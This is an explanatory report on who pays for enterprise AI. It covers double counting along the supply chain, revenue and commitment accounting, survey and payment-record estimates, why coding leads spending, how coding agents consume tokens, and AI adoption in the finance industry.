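# Who pays for AI: business spending on coding and finance, and whether it can support the investment in data centres

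## How does money move through the AI industry?

Enterprise AI spending is the money that businesses pay for AI models and for products built on them. Most of it reaches a few AI developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train and sell their own leading models. The developers rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Oracle. The cloud providers use that income and borrowed money to build data centres and fill them with specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia.

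Businesses at one end of this chain pay far less for AI than the largest cloud companies at the other end spend on capital projects. Menlo Ventures (2026) estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that businesses were paying for AI at a rate of $177 billion a year by September 2026. Dubach (2026) estimated in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* that the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 was more than $690 billion.

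Economists usually describe the industry as a stack of layers. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) divides it into infrastructure, models and applications. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses five layers and counts chips and data tools as separate ones. Some of the largest technology companies operate in all five, while Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly on models.

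### One payment and the companies that share it

Suppose a retailer pays $100 for a coding assistant, a program that writes and corrects software. The amounts in this example are invented, but the order of payments is typical. The assistant's maker has no leading model of its own, so the assistant sends each programmer's request to an AI developer's model. The developer charges the maker for each token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, and these charges come to $60. The developer runs its model in a cloud provider's data centre and pays the provider $30 for the computing. The cloud provider bought its chips from Nvidia earlier, perhaps with a loan, and $15 of their cost can be assigned to this work.

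| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the coding assistant | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Nvidia | $15 | – | $15 |
| Total | $205 | | $100 |

Each company reports its own revenue correctly, but the four revenues add up to $205 when the retailer spent only $100. The total counts Nvidia's $15 four times because that money is in every row. Counting only what the final customer paid, or adding up what each company kept, avoids this double counting and gives $100.

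The developer's $30 is close to the real proportion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computing used to answer customers' requests cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, and that research on future models took much more. A good part of the retailer's money therefore pays for developing future models.

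Double counting is one reason published figures for the "AI market" disagree so widely. Dubach compared four estimates for 2025, which ranged from $37 billion (Menlo Ventures) to $1.478 trillion (the research firm Gartner). Much of the gap comes from scope, since Menlo counted only generative AI bought by businesses. After removing overlapping sales and keeping only revenue that companies had disclosed in filings or executives had stated in dollars, Dubach arrived at a total of $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion.

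The chain of payments is often shorter than in the retailer example. Of the $34 billion a year that Menlo Ventures attributes to coding tools, $24 billion goes to tools that AI developers make themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers pay the developer directly for these tools, so the first row of the table does not apply.

In other chains, money flows back to a company that supplied it. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) valued at about $74 billion based on an April filing. Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it.

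AI developers' revenues are also hard to compare because the companies record sales through cloud providers differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on which company controls the sale to the customer. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by 6 to 10%.

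Nvidia records its revenue when it delivers the chips, while the cloud provider earns the money back over several years of rent. During a building boom, chip sales can therefore run far ahead of what final customers pay, and someone has to fund the difference. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, from an investor's site, divides outside money into payments from customers and capital from investors. Lenders have become an important part of the investor group. The BIS has found that AI investment is outpacing the cloud companies' earnings, and Fortune (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that five of these companies issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their recent yearly average.

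### Tokens and the two ways of charging

A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers quote prices per million tokens and usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. In the week ending October 23, 2026, businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp (2026) paid Anthropic and OpenAI an average of 56 cents per million tokens. At that price, a job that uses five million tokens costs $2.80.

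Five million tokens is a lot of text for a person to exchange with a chatbot, but not for an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent reads files, runs commands and corrects its own errors, and the model usually has to reprocess much of the earlier material at each step. According to Menlo Ventures, agents account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models.

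Customers pay in two main ways. Under a subscription, a business pays a fixed fee for each user. Under consumption pricing, it pays for the amount it uses. Suppose one programmer uses $20 worth of tokens in a month and another uses $400 worth. If each has a $100 subscription, the AI developer receives $200 and loses money on the second programmer. Under consumption pricing, it receives $420, but the employer can't predict its bill exactly. Consumption pricing therefore moves the cost of heavy use from the AI developer to the customer.

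Agents have pushed businesses towards paying for AI by usage. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) describes a shift from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents perform. Kahn reports that business customers on consumption pricing supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of their contracts allow them to cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called this revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

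Buyers might instead prefer to pay for outcomes, that is, only when the AI achieves an agreed result. In a survey for *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, by the venture capital firm Madrona, this was the most popular option but also the one buyers encountered least often.

### Revenue, cash and commitments

Six accounting terms come up constantly in arguments about AI spending, and people often confuse them.

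- **Revenue** is the value of what a company sold to customers during a period.
- **Run-rate revenue** is recent revenue, often one month's, multiplied up to a year.
- **Capital expenditure** is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.
- **Depreciation** spreads the cost of such an asset over its useful life, the number of years for which the company expects it to earn money.
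- **Free cash flow** is the cash that the business generates from its operations, minus capital expenditure.
- **A computing commitment** is a contract that obliges a developer to pay for future computing, much of it whether the developer uses it or not.

A small, hypothetical AI developer sells $100 million of services in a year, including $15 million in December. In January it buys servers for $60 million and expects them to last five years. Over the year it pays $70 million in cash for wages, electricity and rented computing. In December it signs a contract to rent $50 million of computing a year for the next four years.

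| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales over the year | $100m |
| Run-rate revenue | $15m × 12 | $180m |
| Capital expenditure | Servers, in the year of purchase | $60m |
| Depreciation | $60m ÷ 5 | $12m |
| Operating profit | $100m − $70m − $12m | $18m |
| Free cash flow | $100m − $70m − $60m | −$30m |
| Computing commitment | $50m × 4 | $200m |

The company made a profit of $18 million but spent $30 million more cash than it took in. The profit depends on a guess about how long the servers will be useful. If they are useful for only three years, depreciation is $20 million a year and the profit falls to $10 million, although the company's payments stay the same. The $200 million commitment does not affect the other figures until the contract starts.

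Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how widely the measures can differ. Tully gives revenue of $16.3 billion, cash from operations of $3.93 billion and capital expenditure of only $482 million, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Nearly all of the net loss was a non-cash accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Capital expenditure was low because Anthropic's partners had been buying most of the chips. Anthropic's obligations to them appear instead as commitments, which totalled about $895.4 billion by November, almost all for computing and infrastructure.

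Run-rate revenue needs particular care when a company is growing quickly, because it projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of consumption revenue by 13, then adds a month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A simpler method, multiplying third-quarter revenue by four, gives $67.8 billion. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. The $67.8 billion fairly describes the company's recent pace, but it becomes a year's revenue only if customers keep buying at that pace. Menlo's $177 billion is also an annualised rate, not the sum of twelve months' bills.

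### Surveys, payment records and company filings

Nobody has a complete record of what businesses spend on AI. Researchers estimate it from surveys of buyers, payment records and the accounts that companies file with regulators.

A survey is the best way to find out what the money is for and which budget it came from, because invoices don't contain that information. The best-known survey comes from Menlo Ventures. For the 2026 edition, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between September 8 and 26, according to the Chinese newspaper report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). The results include the split between coding and other uses, and an estimate that 55% of AI spending is new money rather than a transfer from software or labour budgets.

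The weakness is in extrapolating a market total from a few hundred survey answers. Respondents decide which budget items count as AI. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) combined the answers with Menlo's own model of the market, leaving out chips, the fees that cloud companies earn for running models, and AI features inside existing software. It is also unclear which countries the totals cover. 岳 presents the 2026 total as worldwide, although the respondents were American, while Dubach read the 2025 total as covering only the United States. Menlo's figure for 2025 fell from $37 billion in the earlier edition to $33 billion in the later one, probably because the first included model training and the second covers only the use of AI.

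Menlo also has a financial interest in the answer, because it has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, the source of the figures on agents. A large market led by Anthropic is good for the firm. That does not make its estimates wrong, and one important estimate can be checked against outside data. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on direct access to models and OpenAI 31%. Ramp's figures for token spending in late October were 60.5% and 35.1%.

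Ramp issues corporate cards and sells software for paying bills, so its figures come from the itemised receipts and invoices of more than 85,000 American businesses. These records show what firms paid and when, so the figures do not depend on anyone's memory or on how a survey question is worded. When Ramp launched its index, Ramp (2025) argued that the US Census Bureau was undercounting AI use because its survey asked whether a business used AI "to produce goods and services", a phrase that a firm with an AI sales chatbot might not apply to itself.

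Payment records are incomplete too. They omit free tools and employees' personal accounts, so Ramp warns that its index probably understates AI use. The mix of firms in the index has the opposite effect. Ramp reports that software start-ups make up less than 10% of its customers, but it accepts that its customers are "high-growth and tech-forward" and that most American firms are smaller. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

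Figures for recent months are also provisional. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp raised its July estimate for the heaviest-spending 1% of firms from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee per month after late transactions arrived. The data on tokens and prices come from a smaller group of firms than the rest, those that use a Ramp product for managing token costs. Ramp earns money when finance departments worry about such costs, and it offers other companies partnerships built on its data, including joint marketing to finance managers.

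Company filings carry the most legal weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is the fullest account of an AI developer's finances, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the interim accounts for 2026, which contain most of the growth. According to the cover, the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

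Filings give much less detail about who the customers are. Anthropic groups them by revenue, and Rijo lists more than 11,900 that brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. These counts do not separate banks from software companies or retailers. The suppliers' accounts also lack detail. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of much larger totals, while a smaller deal with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, is listed separately.

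## How much do businesses spend on AI, and why does so much go on coding?

Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $33 billion on AI in 2025 and were spending at an annualised rate of $176.8 billion in September 2026. Both figures cover only the use of models, which Menlo calls deployment. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the respondents to Menlo's survey together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is a little over 2% of the 2026 figure, so the figure depends mostly on Menlo's own model of the market.

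Most of the growth came from existing customers. Campus Technology reports that the share of enterprises paying for AI rose from 55% to 65%, which means about 18% more customers. Total spending grew 5.4 times, so the average paying company's bill must have grown about 4.5 times, close to the average of 4.7 times that respondents reported. The median respondent's bill grew only 2.2 times, so a small group of heavy spenders accounts for much of the increase. Many of them had not budgeted for it. SaaStr reports that the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times its AI budget and the median enterprise about 1.2 times.

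Menlo's figure for 2025 fell from $37 billion to $33 billion because it no longer includes spending on training, as the breakdown in the previous edition confirms. *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) divided the $37 billion into $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for direct access to models, $1.5 billion for software that connects models to company data, and $4 billion for the infrastructure on which developers and enterprises train models. The same change of definition probably explains why Menlo's figure for 2024 fell from $11.5 billion to $8.5 billion. Menlo now reports model development separately, at a rate of $102.5 billion a year according to 岳. Comparing the new $176.8 billion with the old $37 billion understates the growth, because only the old figure includes training infrastructure.

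The table breaks down both years on the newer definition. The 2025 amounts for coding and chatbots are the 2026 amounts divided by Menlo's growth rates.

| Category | 2025 | Annual rate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | about $4.4bn | $34.0bn |
| Chatbots and general assistants | about $8.3bn | $25.0bn |
| All other applications | about $6.3bn | $18.3bn |
| **Applications, total** | **$19bn** | **$77.3bn** |
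| Everything else, mainly direct access to models | $14bn | $99.5bn |
| **Deployment spending, total** | **$33bn** | **$176.8bn** |

Coding tools passed chatbots during the year and now bring in almost twice as much as all the remaining applications combined. The largest amount, $99.5 billion, is still spent outside applications. Most of it probably comes from companies that pay for tokens to connect their own software to a model, since such payments made up nearly 90% of the equivalent category in 2025.

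Some of this money may appear twice, as in the example of the retailer and its coding assistant. Tully and colleagues described direct model access as the layer behind all AI applications, and weighted their market shares by the size of both start-ups' and enterprises' products. If Menlo used the same approach in 2026, the $99.5 billion includes the assistant maker's purchase of tokens and the $77.3 billion includes the customer's payment for the assistant.

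### Coding as a share of four different totals

Coding tools account for 19% of Menlo's deployment total and 44% of its applications total. Two other producers report much higher shares.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) contains the first breakdown of AI spending by department from Ramp's payment records. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, down from a peak in the summer. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and all other departments together accounted for less than 15%.

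The other estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry to investors and companies. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, attributed over 70% of OpenAI and Anthropic's run-rate revenue to coding in June. They counted the two developers' coding products and the tokens that other companies' coding products use.

| Producer and date | What counts as coding | Share of what | Result |
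|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, September | Purchases of coding tools | All deployment spending | 19% |
| Menlo, September | Purchases of coding tools | Spending on applications | 44% |
| Ramp, October | Everything that engineering teams buy | Spending that Ramp can assign to a department | 72% |
| SemiAnalysis, June | Coding through the developers' own tools or anyone else's | Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | over 70% |

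A single company's bill can produce all of these results. Suppose a software company pays OpenAI and Anthropic $1,000 a month, with these invented amounts:

- $300 for Claude Code, which its engineers use
- $400 for tokens that run a coding agent its engineers built themselves
- $100 for tokens behind a chatbot in the company's own product, which the engineers also pay for
- $200 for chatbot subscriptions for the rest of the staff

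On Menlo's method, only the $300 spent on coding tools counts as coding, which is 30% of the whole bill and 60% of the $500 spent on applications. SemiAnalysis's method also includes the home-made coding agent, which brings the total to $700, or 70%. Ramp's method uses the engineering department's spending, which is $800, or 80%, and includes the customer chatbot even though it has nothing to do with writing code.

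Menlo's 19% is close to a minimum, because it leaves out all the coding that runs on directly purchased tokens. It is harder to say how much that coding would add. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion of deployment spending. About $24 billion of this comes from coding agents and roughly $15 billion from chatbots, which leaves some $83 billion, presumably for direct access. For coding to make up 70% of the three companies' total, about three-quarters of that $83 billion would also have to pay for coding. That is possible, since the makers of coding tools buy a lot of tokens, but it is a large share.

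The SemiAnalysis estimate also implies that coding's share of revenue differs greatly between the two developers. Huang and colleagues put business customers at more than 90% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's. If only businesses paid for coding, it could supply at most 60% of OpenAI's revenue, so for two companies of equal size to average 70%, Anthropic's share would have to be at least 80%. Some programmers pay for personal subscriptions, so the gap could be somewhat smaller. SemiAnalysis says that coding is a larger part of Anthropic's revenue than of OpenAI's, but its estimate comes from a proprietary model whose inputs outsiders can't check.

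Ramp's 72% is the best documented of the high figures because it is based on actual payments. But technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and the heaviest spenders dominate any share measured in dollars, so coding is likely to be a smaller part of a typical firm's bill. The high figures are probably more accurate for the AI developers, which have to pay for the computing.

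### Why coding came first

Menlo argues that businesses spend on AI where agents have an environment to act in, a workflow to learn and a result to verify. Software engineering had all three before AI agents existed.

Programmers have long written automated tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check whether it gives the right answer. An agent can change the code, run these tests, read the error message and try again without a person judging the intermediate attempts. An advertising slogan can't be tested this way because its quality is a matter of opinion. Menlo found much smaller markets in fields of this kind: $1.2 billion in marketing and $0.9 billion in human resources.

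Tests help AI developers as well as their customers, because developers can automatically score a model's attempts at a programming problem and use the scores in training. Tully and colleagues predicted in 2025 that models would keep improving, "especially in verifiable domains such as math and programming". But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and code that passes them can still be insecure or hard to maintain.

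Software work is also entirely digital. The code, bug reports and history of changes are already text, usually in one shared repository. To start work, an AI agent needs permission to read and edit files and run commands. Mistakes are easy to undo before release because the repository keeps every earlier version. By contrast, much of what a personnel manager knows comes from conversations that nobody wrote down.

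AI coding tools cost little compared with engineers' salaries. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which puts the average cost of Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month. For an engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year, $250 a month adds 1.5%, and the tool pays for itself if it saves about 36 minutes in a 40-hour week. For a support worker who costs $40,000, it would have to save three hours a week.

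The calculation is less favourable for heavy users. Workday and Stripe told SemiAnalysis that their employees have budgets of about $2,000 a month. That is 12% of the hypothetical engineer's cost, so the engineer would have to save nearly five hours a week to cover it. The evidence on whether engineers save that much time is mixed, but employers could reasonably expect a return when they signed up, and that was enough to start the spending.

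Engineers also chose many of these tools themselves. Tully and colleagues found that 27% of spending on AI applications in 2025 began with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. Cursor, an independent code editor with AI built in, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired a salesperson for large companies. Its customers were programmers who liked it and asked their employers to pay for it. Tully and colleagues also found that half of developers used AI coding tools every day by late 2025.

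Some employers also encouraged heavy use, not always sensibly. Huang and colleagues describe an internal ranking at Meta of the 250 employees who used the most tokens. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" and had agents do research for hours just to climb the table. Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The ranking closed two days after the press reported on it. Such usage adds to an AI developer's revenue just as useful work does, so some of the early growth in coding would probably not have lasted if managers had watched it more closely.

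Coding agents can also replace purchases of other software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports on a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Heavy use still seems limited to a minority, as about two in ten organisations, and 31% of larger ones, were scaling up coding agents.

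### Where the tokens go when an agent fixes a bug

The remaining cause is that coding agents use far more tokens than people who ask questions. A coding agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that carries out the model's instructions. The harness sends the model a description of the problem and a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as a search for a function name. The harness performs the search, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. This repeats until the model replies that the task is finished.

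In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) traced Claude Code as it fixed a real bug in Ansible, an open-source program for managing computers. The agent found the right file on its second call to the model, but didn't change any code until call 29. In between, it mostly read related tests and supporting files. It then used another 21 calls to test and check the change. The successful repair took 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens in total.

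Few of those tokens were new, because the model processes the whole conversation again on each call. In a simplified case where each call adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the fiftieth. The total for *n* calls is 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

| Calls | Activity | Tokens processed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Find the file | 6,000 | under 1% |
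| 3–29 | Read related code, make the first change | 864,000 | 34% |
| 30–50 | Test and check | 1,680,000 | 66% |
| Total | | 2,550,000 | 100% |

The conversation is only 100,000 tokens long at the end, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens, close to the 2.7 million in the real case. The checking stage has fewer calls than the reading stage but uses almost twice as many tokens, because each call reprocesses the whole conversation so far, which is longer by then. Sepidband and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of bugs, where about two-thirds of the tokens came after the first substantial change to the code. Since the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, a task with twice as many calls uses about four times as many tokens.

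Developers reduce the effect on the bill by storing, or caching, text that the model has recently processed and charging less when the model reads it again. In tests by Sepidband and colleagues, Claude Code with a small Anthropic model used an average of 3.7 million tokens per bug, 98% of which were read from the cache. At the average of 56 cents per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in late October, the Ansible repair would cost about $1.50.

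That is a low price for fixing a bug, but far more than a chat costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a task as a conversation about code used, and 3,500 times as many as a single question. At the same average price per token, a conversation would cost around an eighth of a cent. Rereading the same input was the main expense, even with caching. All eight models date from 2025, but Sepidband and colleagues also found in their more recent tests that agents use most of their tokens on rereading.

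Splitting work among several agents can add to the repetition. *Tokenomics* (2026) studied ChatDev, a system in which agents take different jobs in a software project, and found that code review used the most tokens, because the agents passed the full code back and forth.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose modestly between the cheapest run of a task and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human difficulty ratings predicted cost poorly. Some problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own cost forecasts were also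 poor, and every model underestimated.

Customers also pay for failed attempts. Past experiments reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that these cost more than successful ones, partly because agents retry and some keep going after finding a working solution. In one experiment, cutting the tokens returned by tools by 38.4% raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns looking for the missing information. In another, the cost of the same feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold depending on the harness, the software that runs the agent.

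A better method can remove much of the waste. Sepidband and colleagues had the agent plan its change on a diagram of the program's logic and check the finished code against the plan. With this method, the Ansible repair took 17 calls and 530,000 tokens. Across one benchmark, the method cut token use by more than half with a small model and by about a quarter with a stronger one, without a significant change in the number of bugs fixed. So a good part of what customers now spend on coding pays for repetition they don't want. The AI developers would lose that revenue unless customers used the savings to run more tasks.

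### Who sells the coding tools

AI developers take in $24 billion a year directly from their own coding agents, up from about $1 billion in 2025. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, attributes all of the $24 billion to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Spending on independent tools grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion, led by Cursor, Cognition, Factory and app builders such as Lovable, but their share of the market fell from nearly 80% to 30%.

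Menlo dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The firm considers it the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little supervision. On OpenRouter, traffic from agents tripled in the following week and overtook traffic from people in early February. Before Opus 4.5, a coding tool was mainly a good editor with a model attached, and an independent company could win by building a better editor. Once the model could do most of the job alone, the model makers had the advantage.

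The independents also buy from their competitors. Tully and colleagues attributed Cursor's early success partly to its offering Anthropic's models as soon as they appeared, and estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market in late 2025 and OpenAI 21%. But the independents can send each task to whichever company's model suits it best, which Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to offer.

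*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey by the venture capital firm a16z of executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, found that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding product. Menlo, by contrast, gives established software companies only 4% of coding spending. The dates explain part of the gap, because a16z published in January, before most of the growth in the developers' own agents. The a16z survey also excluded coding start-ups, which buy a lot of tokens, and 65% of its respondents preferred established suppliers when they had the choice. A company can also give Copilot to every engineer and still spend more on a few heavy users of Claude Code.

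a16z owns part of OpenAI and, like Menlo, published a survey in which its own investment led the wider market for models. The two firms' agreement on coding is therefore more credible than their rankings. Wang and colleagues also found that Anthropic led in software development, and that token-heavy coding work accounted for much of its gains among big companies.

These positions could change quickly. The market moved from independents to developers in a single year, and Kharazian points to SpaceXAI, whose coding product competes with Claude Code. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6%. Rojas argues, however, that teams build their reviews and tests around one tool and find it hard to switch, which favours the present leaders.

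### Which other work could follow

Outside coding, Menlo's figures for individual departments are small.

| Department | Annual rate, September 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0bn | 7.7× |
| Customer service | $2.7bn | 4.3× |
| IT support | $1.6bn | 2.3× |
| Sales | $1.4bn | 3.6× |
| Marketing | $1.2bn | 1.8× |
| Human resources | $0.9bn | 2.5× |

Customer service has some of coding's advantages. The conversations are already text or recorded speech, and a company can see whether a customer came back with the same complaint. But support staff cost much less than engineers, and a typical exchange is short and uses few tokens. Kharazian expects such work to run on cheaper, faster models instead of the most profitable ones. Customer service's share of classified spending in Ramp's data rose from 0.8% to 13.3% in four months, but a handful of large customers could have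 caused this because the heaviest spenders dominate the sample. Menlo's figure of $2.7 billion, which counts only specialised applications, suggests a much smaller market than Ramp's share does.

Cybersecurity is the closest match to coding. An attack on a test system either works or fails, the material is all code, and specialists are expensive. Huang and colleagues predicted in June that security work would grow even faster than coding had if Anthropic released its Mythos model again. The number of tokens per task is less certain. In experiments by Sepidband and colleagues, agents took far fewer steps to repair known security flaws than to fix ordinary bugs. Searching a large program for unknown flaws could use many more tokens because the search has no natural stopping point.

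Like coding, data science is done on computers by expensive staff, and an agent can run its own calculations. SemiAnalysis found that employers often give data scientists the largest AI budgets, because big datasets require more tokens. But a calculation can run without errors and still be the wrong one for the question, so a person has to check more of the reasoning than in coding.

Law and medicine also employ expensive professionals, but their work is harder to check automatically than code. Menlo reports that the legal companies Harvey and Legora rebuilt their contract review around agents. It estimates spending on independent healthcare applications at $3.7 billion, up from about $1.5 billion for all healthcare AI in 2025. The largest healthcare product was software that writes up doctors' notes. Doctors can read and correct these notes within minutes, whereas a missed clause in a contract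 may go unnoticed for years.

Most office work falls between these cases. Huang and colleagues expect general-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot to repeat the growth of coding in office work. Drafting a report or filling in a spreadsheet is digital work that an agent can do in a loop, but somebody still has to read the result, and their time limits how much a company can usefully hand over. Finance has highly paid staff and mostly digital work. A program can check whether a set of accounts balances, but an investment recommendation can take months to prove right or wrong.

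## How much does the finance industry spend on AI?

Financial firms are among the most likely to use AI, and some are among its heaviest buyers, but the evidence does not establish that finance is the second main area of AI spending after coding. The payment records that show engineering's share of spending do not give a share for finance. Financial firms also spend part of their AI money on coding, so the two totals overlap.

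### Financial firms, finance departments and financial products

"AI spending in finance" can mean what banks, insurers and investment firms spend on AI for any purpose, what the finance department of any company spends on AI, or what anyone spends on AI products built for financial work. A bank's spending on Claude Code for its programmers counts only under the first definition, while any spending on a general chatbot that a carmaker's accountants use for invoices counts only under the second.

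The finance industry's spending on AI overlaps with spending on coding. Suppose a bank and a software company are the only two buyers of AI, and each spends $100.

| Buyer | Coding | Financial work | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $60 | $25 | $15 | $100 |
| Software company | $80 | $5 | $15 | $100 |
| Total | $140 | $30 | $30 | $200 |

Spending on coding makes up 70% of the $200, and the bank's spending makes up 50%. These shares add up to 120% because both include the $60 the bank spent on coding. Counting that $60 once gives a combined share of 90%. Financial work is only 15% of the total, although the bank supplied half the money.

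In Ramp's records, finance departments account for less than 15% of AI spending, even when combined with sales, marketing, legal and executive teams. Engineering and customer service account for the rest. Kharazian reports modest growth among the executives.

The market for specialised financial products also seems small. Menlo Ventures estimates spending on AI applications other than coding tools and chatbots at $18.3 billion a year. Customer service, IT support, sales, marketing and human resources account for $7.8 billion of that, and independent healthcare applications for another $3.7 billion. If those amounts don't overlap, $6.8 billion is left for finance, law and all other specialised products, which is a fifth of what businesses spend on coding tools. The $6.8 billion excludes tools that banks build themselves on a developer's model, because Menlo counts those as direct access to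 models.

If finance is a second centre of AI spending, it must be because of the AI that financial firms buy for all their work, including programming.

### Adoption by industry

Ramp's payment records are the best evidence that financial firms spend heavily on AI. Kharazian found that the top 1% of spenders in the sample provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue there, and that they are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Spending has not spread far beyond those sectors.

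Kharazian doesn't say how the group divides among the three sectors. Venture-backed companies are young companies that have sold stakes to venture capital funds. In finance they are typically payments, lending or trading start-ups, and many are essentially software companies. Their AI bills probably look more like those of a software start-up than of a bank with 100,000 employees. The finding shows that some financial firms spend heavily on AI, but it is weak evidence about large banks and insurers.

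The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks industries by AI adoption rate. The information sector, which includes software and publishing, has ranked first since 2023, with finance and insurance close behind. Manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and accommodation and food services follow in that order. The data come from Ramp, so they do not independently confirm Ramp's findings, and the figure of "more than half of all businesses" paying for AI covers only Ramp customers. A firm with one subscription also counts the same in these rates as a firm that spends millions.

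The U.S. Census Bureau's survey covers a much wider range of firms than Ramp's data. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also ranks finance second to the information sector in AI use, with both well above the national rate. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question that Ramp had criticised, so that it covers AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The national rate was still only 19.8% in May, against 56.8% among Ramp's customers in October, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that uses Ramp.

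Estimates of adoption in finance depend heavily on which firms the researchers ask and what they count.

| Firms covered | Date | What counts as use | Finance | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms of all sizes | May 2026 | AI in any business function | 33.9% | 19.8% |
| Very large American firms | Winter 2025–26 | AI in any business function | 50–60% | – |
| British financial firms | Published November 2024 | Any AI, including older kinds | 75% | – |
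| Financial firms in a trade survey | August 2026 | Broad or embedded use of newer AI in data and technology work | 95% | – |

Firm size explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Finance includes a few giant banks and many small insurance agencies and advisers, and a count of firms weights them all equally. The figure for very large firms comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, which reports similar rates for those in information and professional services.

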